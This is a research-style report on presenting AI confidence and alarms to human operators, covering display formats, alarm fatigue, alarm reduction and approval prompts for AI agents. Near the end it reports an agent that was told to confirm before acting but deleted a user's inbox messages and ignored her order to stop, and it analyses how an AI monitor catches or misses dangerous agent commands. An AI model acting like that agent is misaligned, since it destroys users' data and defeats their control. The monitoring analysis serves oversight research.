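The difference between the two experiments makes sense if confidence information helps mainly when it changes the best decision. With two vehicles to choose from, a student who can't check the advice should still follow it if it is 60% likely to be right, so neither note changed what that student should do. But advice that is right only 25% of the time is usually worth rejecting.

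A "somewhat confident" note also did not help by prompting students to look more closely, although they had up to 25 seconds per mission. This was true even when the display showed how the system had scored each vehicle. The scores by themselves helped students accept more of the right advice and decide faster, but did not help them reject more of the wrong advice.

### Changing only the format

Price compared different ways of displaying the same confidence levels. In the first of two studies, young adults saw a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% and pressed a key to show which it was. The confidence appeared as a number, a bar, a pie chart, a patch of colour, a scale with labelled categories or a cartoon face. Price tested most formats both with and without a printed number.

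Participants took 1.52 seconds on average to read a colour, compared with 1.12 for a plain number. When they also had to play a block-matching game, they read a pie chart in 1.60 seconds if it included a number and 1.98 if it didn't, and they made fewer mistakes with a numbered colour than with colour alone. However, participants had to name a percentage, which favours displays that contain one. Operators who only need to know whether to stop might read a colour as quickly as a number.

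The second study tested whether format affects decisions. One hundred people chose prescription drug plans from a table of 15, with 45 seconds for each choice. An automatic aid recommended one plan, and they could accept the advice, reject it or look at some alternatives first. Four groups of 20 saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a labelled scale or a face, and a fifth group was not shown its confidence. Price had expected faces to work best, because people read expressions automatically.

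Format made no significant difference to trust, accuracy or speed. The group with no confidence display suggests why. In half of the trials, the stated confidence matched how often the advice was right. Price scored each response from 1 for immediate rejection to 4 for immediate acceptance:

| Share of advice that was right | Average score with a confidence display | Average score without one |
|---|---|---|
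| 25% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 2.9 |

People without a display also followed good advice more often than bad, presumably because they could judge it from the table of plans. The display added little that people couldn't find out for themselves. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest effect of format, but knowing what operators would miss without a display is more basic than choosing its format.

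*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) found that a forecaster's stated confidence influenced people's decisions even when the display also showed numerical uncertainty. The effect was strongest near the boundary between two decisions. Adding "low confidence" to a percentage may therefore change how people act on it, though not always for the better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept AI answers but no more accurate.

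More detail does not reliably help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with AI-written answers, compared uncertainty cues at several levels of detail. Cues on individual tokens, the words or parts of words a language model produces one at a time, made people agree with the AI more but no better at finding errors. Cues on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. People may take a display of uncertainty to mean that someone has already checked the answer.

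### Which number to show

If the designer chooses to show a number, it has to help the operator answer a question they have. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports a University of Michigan experiment in which 60 students had to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick and look for people in photos from simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time. An automatic detector called out "Danger" when it found a person and was otherwise silent.

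Each student saw one of three measures of the detector's accuracy: its overall share of correct judgements, its predictive values (PPV for alerts and NPV for silence), or its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent). Every student worked with a less accurate detector (a d′ of 1.5) and a more accurate one (3.0). The table shows how often they relied on silence, meaning they neither checked the photos nor reported a threat.

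| Figures shown | Less accurate detector | Reliance on silence | More accurate detector | Reliance on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 84% | 78% and 97% | 91% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

All three rows describe the same two detectors, so the differences in reliance come from which statistic students saw. An NPV of 92% means the detector is right 92% of the time when it is silent, which is what students need to know to decide whether they can safely ignore the photos. A correct-rejection rate of 69% doesn't measure this, but it sounds worrying. Students who saw it kept switching to the photos, and their tracking suffered.

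Their total scores for both jobs together were also the lowest. Using the less accurate detector, they averaged 9.9 points out of 15, compared with 10.6 for people shown overall accuracy and 11.0 for people shown predictive values. The last two scores did not differ significantly. The choice of figure did not significantly affect trust ratings, responses to alerts or success at finding people.

Threats were present in 30% of trials, and Du and colleagues expect predictive values to have a greater advantage when threats are rarer. Showing overall accuracy would then be risky, as it would be for the hypothetical monitor with 90% reliability and a PPV of 8%.

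The placement and format of the figure may also matter in some tasks. Du and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in which people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer with its likelihood of being right than when it separated the two. A random mesh pattern also worked better than a pie chart.

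### Error rates beside AI scores

Many AI tools in radiology show a score, sometimes with a colour, that has no fixed meaning. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) note that one mammogram product scores exams from 1 to 10 while another uses percentages. A software update can change what a score of 3 means, and two radiologists may disagree about whether that score calls for a biopsy. Adding colours doesn't solve this, because a red score needs as much explanation as a high one.

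They propose showing two error rates next to each score, based on the hospital's own past cases. The false discovery rate (1 − PPV) is the share of exams with that score or higher in which the patient turned out to be healthy. The false omission rate (1 − NPV) is the share of exams with lower scores in which the patient turned out to have the disease. In their example, a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%.

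The radiologist learns that even among exams at or above this score, only 2 in 100 show cancer. That is far more useful than "0.2", but it is easy to misread because the 2% is an average that includes exams with much higher scores. If the risk rises with the score, an exam at exactly 0.2 has between a 0.24% and a 2% chance of showing cancer. A designer who wants to show the risk for one patient should calculate it from past exams with similar scores, if there are enough.

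Bernstein and colleagues present their proposal as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by having radiologists read the same images twice, at least a month apart, once with the error rates and once without. It is encouraging that predictive values helped in the Michigan study, but those students were looking for people in drone photos and saw the same two figures for a whole block of trials.

### The display people prefer

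Asking users which display they like is cheap, but their answers can be a poor guide to how well they will perform. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, had ten radiologists in Melbourne look for lung nodules and masses in 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which contained one. They read the images without AI and with three versions of the same AI's output. The table gives their AUCs, the measure used in the Dutch screening study:

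| Display | AUC | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | Significantly better |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | No significant difference |
| Text, confidence score and marked image | 0.80 | No significant difference |

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with text, a score and a marked image, even though it did not improve their accuracy. In a statement from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, Tang warned against designing interfaces based only on what users prefer.

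The study does not show that scores make radiologists worse. The drop from 0.82 to 0.77 could be due to chance, and Tang and colleagues compared each version only with no AI, not with the other versions. The radiologists also had only 25 seconds per image, which may not have been enough to use the fuller displays. The marked image might have helped if they had had unlimited time.

Preference also did not match performance when only the wording of AI advice changed. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged whether claims were true, with AI advice in several rhetorical styles. The style they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked only in the middle for preference. Participants became more confident after every style of advice, even those that did not make them more accurate.

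### Dashboards and conversation

A conversational interface differs most from a traffic light, because operators can ask it why an alert appeared. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested one with 57 people who had some experience of AI but were not necessarily drone operators. Participants reviewed 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones and judged whether the system's verdict on each was right. The system was right on 14 and wrong on 6.

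One group saw only the verdict. The second had a dashboard with charts of what had influenced the verdict and a tool for testing changes to the data. The third could get the same analyses in ordinary prose by questioning a language model. The researchers included wrong verdicts with high confidence and correct ones with low confidence, so that nobody could rely on the system's confidence alone.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
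|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. The conversation group did barely better than that, and the dashboard group did slightly better than the conversation group. Both groups beat the people who saw only the verdict, but mostly by agreeing with a system that was usually right.

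Participants rated the conversational explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90). Yet they almost always gave up a correct first answer when the system contradicted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose makes people more likely to accept advice and overlook uncertainty. Their significance tests compared all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the difference between either and the verdict alone.

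### Matching the format to the decision

The guide below separates what the experiments found from what seems to follow. Most rows rest on a single study.

| The operator has to | Suitable format | What experiments have shown | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two actions, such as stop or continue | A light with a word | Not tested directly in these studies | The light loses nothing useful if its boundary is where the best action changes |
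| Choose among several options | Numbers, with a note when the top options are close | In Markus and colleagues, lights did better on one email and worse on two | Separate colours can exaggerate or hide differences between rival options |
| Follow advice that varies in quality | Confidence updated for each case, with a graph if its direction matters | McGuirl and Sarter found fewer stalls than with overall reliability alone | An updated number or light might do as well |
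| Divide attention between a monitor and other work | PPV beside an alert, NPV beside an "all normal" light | Du and colleagues found better total scores than with hit and correct-rejection rates | The advantage grows when faults are rare |
| Read an exact level quickly | A number, alone or on a symbol | Price found that people read a number faster than a colour | The same holds for trained operators |
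| Judge an image in a few seconds | Short text | Tang and colleagues found better accuracy than without AI | Scores and marked images can be available on request |
| Work out why an alert appeared | A dashboard of the evidence | Nguyen and colleagues found better decisions than with the verdict alone | Operators should record their own judgement before they see the system's explanation |

One display can combine several of these formats. The hospital's red lamp for its mammogram tool could be labelled "DO NOT USE TOOL", with "11 errors in the last 250 checked exams" underneath and a graph of the monthly error rate one click away. The radiologist needs only the lamp to know whether to use the tool today, but the clinical lead needs the count and the graph to decide whether to call the supplier or withdraw the tool.

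## Keeping alarms few and credible enough to be answered

Even a clearly labeled red lamp is useless if it comes on so often that people stop responding. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, but the term covers several problems. An operator may no longer notice the alarm, may notice it and decide it is probably false, or may be too busy to answer it. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or shown exactly how it depends on the number of alarms.

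### Habituation, discounting and overload

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, as when you stop noticing a clock's tick. It depends on how often the signal occurs, regardless of what it means. Discounting, which causes the cry-wolf effect, is an often rational judgement that the alarm is probably false.

Operators are overloaded when alarms require more time than they have. If $\lambda$ alarms arrive per hour and each takes $t$ minutes to deal with, an hour's alarms require $\lambda t$ minutes of work. At 40 alarms an hour and two minutes each, that is 80 minutes, so the operator will leave some unanswered even if every alarm is true.

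| Problem | What it depends on | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Number of repetitions | Fewer repetitions, distinct sounds |
| Discounting | PPV and the cost of a mistake | Better sensors, stricter thresholds, an easy way to check |
| Overload | Alarm rate, time per alarm, other work | Fewer alarms, grouping, more staff |

To an observer, all three look like an operator ignoring an alarm. Experiments can tell them apart by changing the alarm's reliability, the operator's ability to check it, or the amount of other work, while keeping the other two constant.

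### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Getty and colleagues varied the positive predictive value (PPV) of a warning while people did a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties based on tracking accuracy and response speed. People responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, their response times split into a fast cluster and a slow one. These strategies were close to the best possible given the payoffs, so the slow responses look more like people discounting the warning than failing to notice it.

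*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in which alarms were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, a pattern called probability matching. About 10% answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

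Probability matching sounds sensible but is never the best strategy when all the alarms look alike. If an alarm has a PPV of $p$ and the operator answers a random share $r$ of alarms, the share of correct decisions is:

$$r\,p + (1-r)(1-p)$$

When 25% of alarms are true (a PPV of 25%), an operator who matches that rate by answering a random 25% of them makes the correct decision 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm is correct 75% of the time. If a miss is harmful enough, answering every alarm is better than either, as long as the operator has time.

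Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in the simulated chemical plant at Berlin. The monitor flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. They varied how many containers were faulty so that the PPV, the share of alarms that were correct, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for different groups. Participants first practised with feedback and learned the monitor's true reliability, as in the Berlin experiments on levels.

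In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, students whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10% answered only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90% answered nearly all. The averages at the lower PPVs resembled probability matching, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

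Habituation can't explain this pattern, because the students ignored the alarm they saw less often. Based on the hit and false-alarm rates, the alarm with a PPV of 90% must have gone off for about 73 of every 100 containers, and the alarm with a PPV of 10% for about 42. But the main part of the experiment lasted under half an hour, so it doesn't rule out habituation over months of work.

The students who answered only some alarms tended to answer more than matching would predict. At a PPV of 50%, for example, they answered 66%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students were reluctant to ignore an alarm altogether. Meyer had found a similar reluctance, and that worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display people were already reading.

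In the first experiment, all the students relied on the green light where it was right at least 86% of the time, even if nine out of ten red lights were false. Other studies found that false alarms also made people trust a system less when it gave no alarm. This result suggests that does not always happen, although Manzey and colleagues did not design the experiments to detect the effect.

### Giving operators a way to check

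In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students access to an image that always showed whether a container was faulty. Opening and reading the image took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't order chemicals. Having access to the image almost eliminated ignored alarms. Even with a PPV of 10%, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and checking the image was the most common response.

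Students made better decisions about the less reliable alarms. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, but to only 82% at a PPV of 70%, because they often acted on the more reliable alarm without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs over-checking, which takes time from other work. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, students completed about 61 orders per 100 containers, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The 14 lost orders were worth 21 points. But ignoring all 42 alarms at a PPV of 10% would have missed about four faults. A wrong decision scored four points less than a right one, so the misses would have lost about 17 points. The checks therefore saved roughly as many points as they lost, and in a real plant a miss would usually do far more harm than a few late orders.

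The third experiment made checking harder by requiring its 60 students to inspect two readings, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern was much the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. At a PPV of 10%, they now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30%, checking was still the most common response. A designer can therefore expect an easy check to prevent much of the discounting, unless the operator has too little time to use it.

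Work by other researchers supports the general pattern. Schuler's 2024 dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people followed alarms without checking more often as PPV rose, and checked more often as reliability fell. Manzey and colleagues summarise a review by Bliss of alarms with PPVs of 50% to 75%. At most 12% of people gave all-or-nothing responses in studies where they could check, compared with up to 52% where they couldn't.

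A check in real use may be less conclusive than the Berlin image, which was never wrong. The check also has to be independent of the alarm. If an AI agent reports that a payment looks suspicious, asking the same agent to explain may only produce a fluent explanation that repeats the same mistake. A link that opens the invoice next to the original order would let the operator judge the payment directly.

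Easy checks may also reduce the need for amber. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more demanding and found no advantage of staged alarms over binary ones, although one might expect the extra levels to help people decide which alarms to check.

When operators have no chance to check whether an alarm is real, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response if the PPV is above 50%, since operators will answer nearly every alarm anyway. If the PPV is lower but a miss would be dangerous, they recommend a binding rule to answer every alarm. Airlines already have such a rule for the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision.

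### Alarm counts in hospitals

The least reliable Berlin alarm was about as reliable as the alarms nurses hear in intensive care. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false, a PPV of about 11%.

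A nurse with two such patients would hear about 16 monitor alarms an hour, plus those from other equipment. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit. Nearly half came from equipment such as infusion pumps and ventilators, so better heart monitors alone would still have left many alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) notes that nurses often have several patients whose alarms can sound at once, and then have to choose between them.

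The best-known evidence that alarms that call for no action slow people's responses is *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a study of 36 nurses filmed for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of patient alarms called for no action, compared with 99% on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when there had been more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

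This fits all three explanations. If a child's monitor has given false alarms all morning, the nurse has good reason to discount the next one, and a period with many alarms is probably also busy. The study shows the delay is real, but a hospital couldn't tell from it whether to buy better sensors or hire more nurses.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. We would expect a difference if alarm fatigue simply built up with exposure, but a survey this small could easily miss a moderate one. It also measured what nurses reported, not how they responded to alarms.

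Alerts from AI models add little to the total number of alarms, but staff may discount them because so many other alarms sound. In a ten-bed unit, the model that predicts deaths in intensive care would give about three alarms a day at its looser threshold, while monitors would sound about 1,870 times a day at the rate found by Drew and colleagues. But the model's PPV of about 13% is hardly better than that of the heart-rhythm alarms, so doctors and nurses might discount its alerts just as much. These figures don't measure how staff respond to the model's alerts.

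### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Even accurate alarms can add to a problem when operators receive too many to answer. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, several hours after an electrical storm had disturbed the plant. The control system showed one control valve as open when it was shut, much as the lamp at Three Mile Island had shown an open valve as closed. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

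A severe disturbance pushes many readings past their limits at once, so most alarms in a flood may be correct. But operators need to find what started it, which is harder with 275 separate messages. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have helped but might not have prevented the explosion.

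The control room at Three Mile Island had a similar flood of more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes. One button silenced every alarm and stopped all the flashing lights, so operators who wanted quiet could no longer see which alarms were new. A silence button should stop the sound but leave each light flashing until someone acknowledges that alarm.

### How many alarms are too many?

The process industries have two main guides to acceptable alarm rates. EEMUA 191 comes from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their limits for the average load on one operator in normal running are similar:

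| Average rate | Alarms per hour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | 6 | Very likely acceptable |
| One every 5 minutes | 12 | About the most an operator can manage |
| One every 2 minutes | 30 | Probably too demanding |
| More than one a minute | Over 60 | Very likely unacceptable |

A plant can have a low average alarm rate and still have floods, so ISA-18.2 also recommends that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. If alarms arrived independently at an average of one every ten minutes, only about one period in 100 million would contain that many. A plant that meets the average but has floods therefore almost certainly has many alarms with a shared cause.

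The limits may be stricter than people need in the short run. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which students did almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. They did significantly worse at 20, but grouping the alarms by priority improved their performance by about 40%.

Grouping by priority helps only if few alarms have high priority. The usual recommendation is 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a follow-up experiment that used this split with working refinery operators and pipeline controllers and tested rates of 15 to 30 alarms in ten minutes. The experiment lasted only 60 minutes, and a rate that people can manage for an hour may be too high for a whole shift.

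None of these limits accounts for reliability. Six alarms an hour is an acceptable rate, but if all six are false, the operator has good reason to ignore them. A designer therefore needs a target for PPV as well as for the number of alarms.

### How to shorten the list

Raising thresholds is one way to reduce alarms, but it can miss real faults. Many alarms can go without that cost, so it makes sense to remove those first:

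1. **Count every alarm.** Record how often each one occurs over several weeks, how long it lasts and what the operator did about it. A few alarms often account for most of the total.
2. **Delete any alarm that requires no action.** If nobody can say what the operator should do, the message belongs in a log or on a status display. "Pump started" is useful information, but nobody has to respond to it.
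3. **Add delays and deadbands.** A delay holds back an alarm until the problem has lasted for a set time. A deadband separates the value that starts an alarm from the value that clears it. For example, a tank alarm might start at 90% full and clear at 85%, so that ripples around 90% don't set it off repeatedly. Common starting delays are 15 seconds for a flow or pressure and 60 for a level or temperature, but the delay must always leave enough time to act.
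4. **Group consequences under their cause.** If a pump stops, the display can show one alarm for the pump and list the resulting low flow and low pressure beneath it.
5. **Suppress alarms that are normal in the current operating mode.** Low flow through a pump is a fault while the pump should be running, but not during maintenance. The display should show which alarms are suppressed, why and until when.

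Delays and deadbands mainly remove repeated alarms, and grouping mainly prevents alarm floods. Deleting alarms that need no action reduces operators' workload and raises the share of remaining alarms that are worth answering.

### Testing alarm reduction in a nuclear control room

A simulator experiment in Norway tested many of these methods with six two-person crews of professional operators from a Finnish nuclear plant. Each crew handled 16 disturbances, from a simple turbine shutdown to a ruptured steam generator tube. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports the results.

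The researchers compared three levels of alarm reduction. The first showed every alarm. The second removed status messages, alarms irrelevant to the operating mode and alarms caused by brief fluctuations, cutting the number of alarms by about half. The third, the strongest, also removed alarms that followed from another alarm, such as a "high" alarm once the level had reached "very high", and left about a quarter of the original number.

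They also varied where the alarms appeared. One display had about 1,400 alarms in fixed positions, as on a traditional control panel. Another had fixed positions for the key alarms and a scrolling list for the rest. A third combined lists with alarms on diagrams of the plant. The less important alarms either stayed visible in a separate low-priority list or were hidden until an operator asked for them.

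All the crews detected and handled every disturbance, and no version of the alarm system significantly affected how well they kept the plant under control. The versions had a few effects on the operators' tasks and workload, but these mostly depended on how complex the disturbance was. The researchers ran many statistical tests with a lenient significance threshold, so some of these effects were probably due to chance.

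The operators themselves had much clearer preferences:

| Choice | Operators who ranked it first, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Strongest alarm reduction | 10 |
| Moderate reduction | 2 |
| No reduction | 0 |
| Suppressed alarms available on request | 10 |
| Separate low-priority list | 2 |
| Key alarms in fixed positions, the rest in a list | 8 |

The researchers suggest that such a large reduction made little difference because skilled operators with well-designed screens could get the same information elsewhere. When the list filled up, for instance, some stopped reading it and used the fixed alarms. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The result is weak evidence that reducing alarms is pointless, but it shows that a 75% cut does not guarantee a better response. The rankings don't settle the matter either, because performance can differ from preference,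 as it did with the radiologists' displays.

The operators found little value in the low-priority list and worried that someone might read the wrong list in a hurry. But they didn't want the alarms deleted, because after a reactor shutdown they use many of them to confirm that everything has happened as expected. Several also worried that the strongest level of alarm reduction might hide something important. They opposed letting operators change the level during a shift, since a colleague who didn't notice the change might misread a screen showing few alarms.

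### From 120 alerts an hour to six

Suppose one person supervises 40 AI agents that process insurance claims. Their dashboard produces 120 alerts an hour, and the target is six. The team reviews a log of 100 working hours and finds that only 200 of the 12,000 alerts required someone to act, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.7%.

| Alert | Before, per hour | Change | After, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
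| Claim finished | 45 | Move to the log | 0 |
| Agent responding slowly | 30 | Wait 60 seconds | 0.5 |
| More than 100 claims waiting | 13 | Clear only below 80 | 0.5 |
| Claim file unreadable | 20 | Group under "database unreachable" | 0.5 |
| Database unreachable | 1 | Keep | 1 |
| No heartbeat from agent | 8 | Suppress during planned restarts | 0.5 |
| Payment may be wrong | 3 | Keep | 3 |
| Total | 120 | | 6 |

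If each alert takes two minutes to handle, the workload falls from 240 minutes an hour, which one person can't do, to 12 minutes. Each database failure used to produce about 20 alerts within seconds and now produces one.

Each change also loses something:

- **Finished claims.** A sudden lack of "claim finished" messages used to be a clue that the agents had stopped. The dashboard should now show how many claims they have finished in the last ten minutes.
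- **Slow agents.** The operator learns of a lasting slowdown a minute later, and no longer hears about short ones, which can be an early sign that a server is failing. A graph of their number would keep that sign visible.
- **Waiting claims.** The alert stays on when the queue has fallen to 90, so it sometimes makes the backlog look worse than it is.
- **Unreadable files.** Five files in the log were damaged but happened to come up while the database was unreachable. Grouping hides all five unless the agents try the files again once the connection returns.
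- **Missing heartbeats.** Three agents failed to come back after a planned restart. If the suppression ends after ten minutes, the operator still finds out, but up to ten minutes late.

The new total of 600 alerts includes 195 of the 200 that called for action, so the PPV rises to about 33%. That is well below the 70% at which people in the laboratory answered nearly every alarm. But the Berlin students checked most alarms at a PPV of 30%, even with the extra task, so 33% may be good enough if every alert opens the claim or payment it concerns.

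Half of the remaining alerts are about payments. Before setting a stricter threshold for these alerts, the team should compare the cost of the wrong payments it would miss with the six minutes an hour the operator now spends checking.

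## Asking people to approve or stop an AI agent's actions

An approval prompt pauses an AI agent until a person allows or refuses its next step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they reviewed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Users who no longer read the prompts click "allow" to keep the work moving, rather than leaving them unanswered as nurses may do with alarms they no longer believe.

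A program outside the agent has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Why identical prompts carry so little information

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval before every command it runs, and 1 command in 200 is dangerous. Because the prompt appears whether or not the command is dangerous, its positive predictive value (PPV) is the base rate, 0.5%. The user learns nothing from the prompt's appearance and has to look for the danger in the text of each request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 16 seconds for each plain prompt. At that rate,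 200 requests take almost an hour.

The text of an approval prompt may not reveal the danger either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

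Many people click "Always Allow" just to dismiss approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants did this, and only 3 read the prompts carefully.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

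The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The published figures give this breakdown:

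| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having both the testers and auto mode check every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands if 1 in 200 were dangerous, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The planted command is much better evidence of how carefully people reviewed commands. Users rejected plans, which describe the work an agent intends to do, far more often (39%).

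### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the study a week before making auto mode the default on three of its subscription plans. The testers also worked in a throwaway test environment, where a miss does almost no harm. Developers may look harder at a command that could erase their own work.

It's also unclear how many of the testers could have recognised the danger. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption to its chart, which is reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but people who have just seen 50 harmless prompts also have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who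 clicked fastest.

Anthropic's data from real sessions have a different weakness, because users could choose between manual approval and auto mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

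The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. It also reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, though with so few actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If both reported rates held and 5 in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would block about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones per 1,000. Its PPV would be about 50%, a hundred times that of a prompt for every action.

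*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through hidden instructions, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

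The experiment is good evidence that people miss a dangerous request that looks like all the others. It didn't test whether they would catch one that looked different, because it didn't vary the prompt's colour, wording or severity marking.

Surveys by other researchers support the first conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

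Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved agents' actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Training people on past incidents may therefore do little to change how they answer approval prompts.

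### What research on security warnings adds

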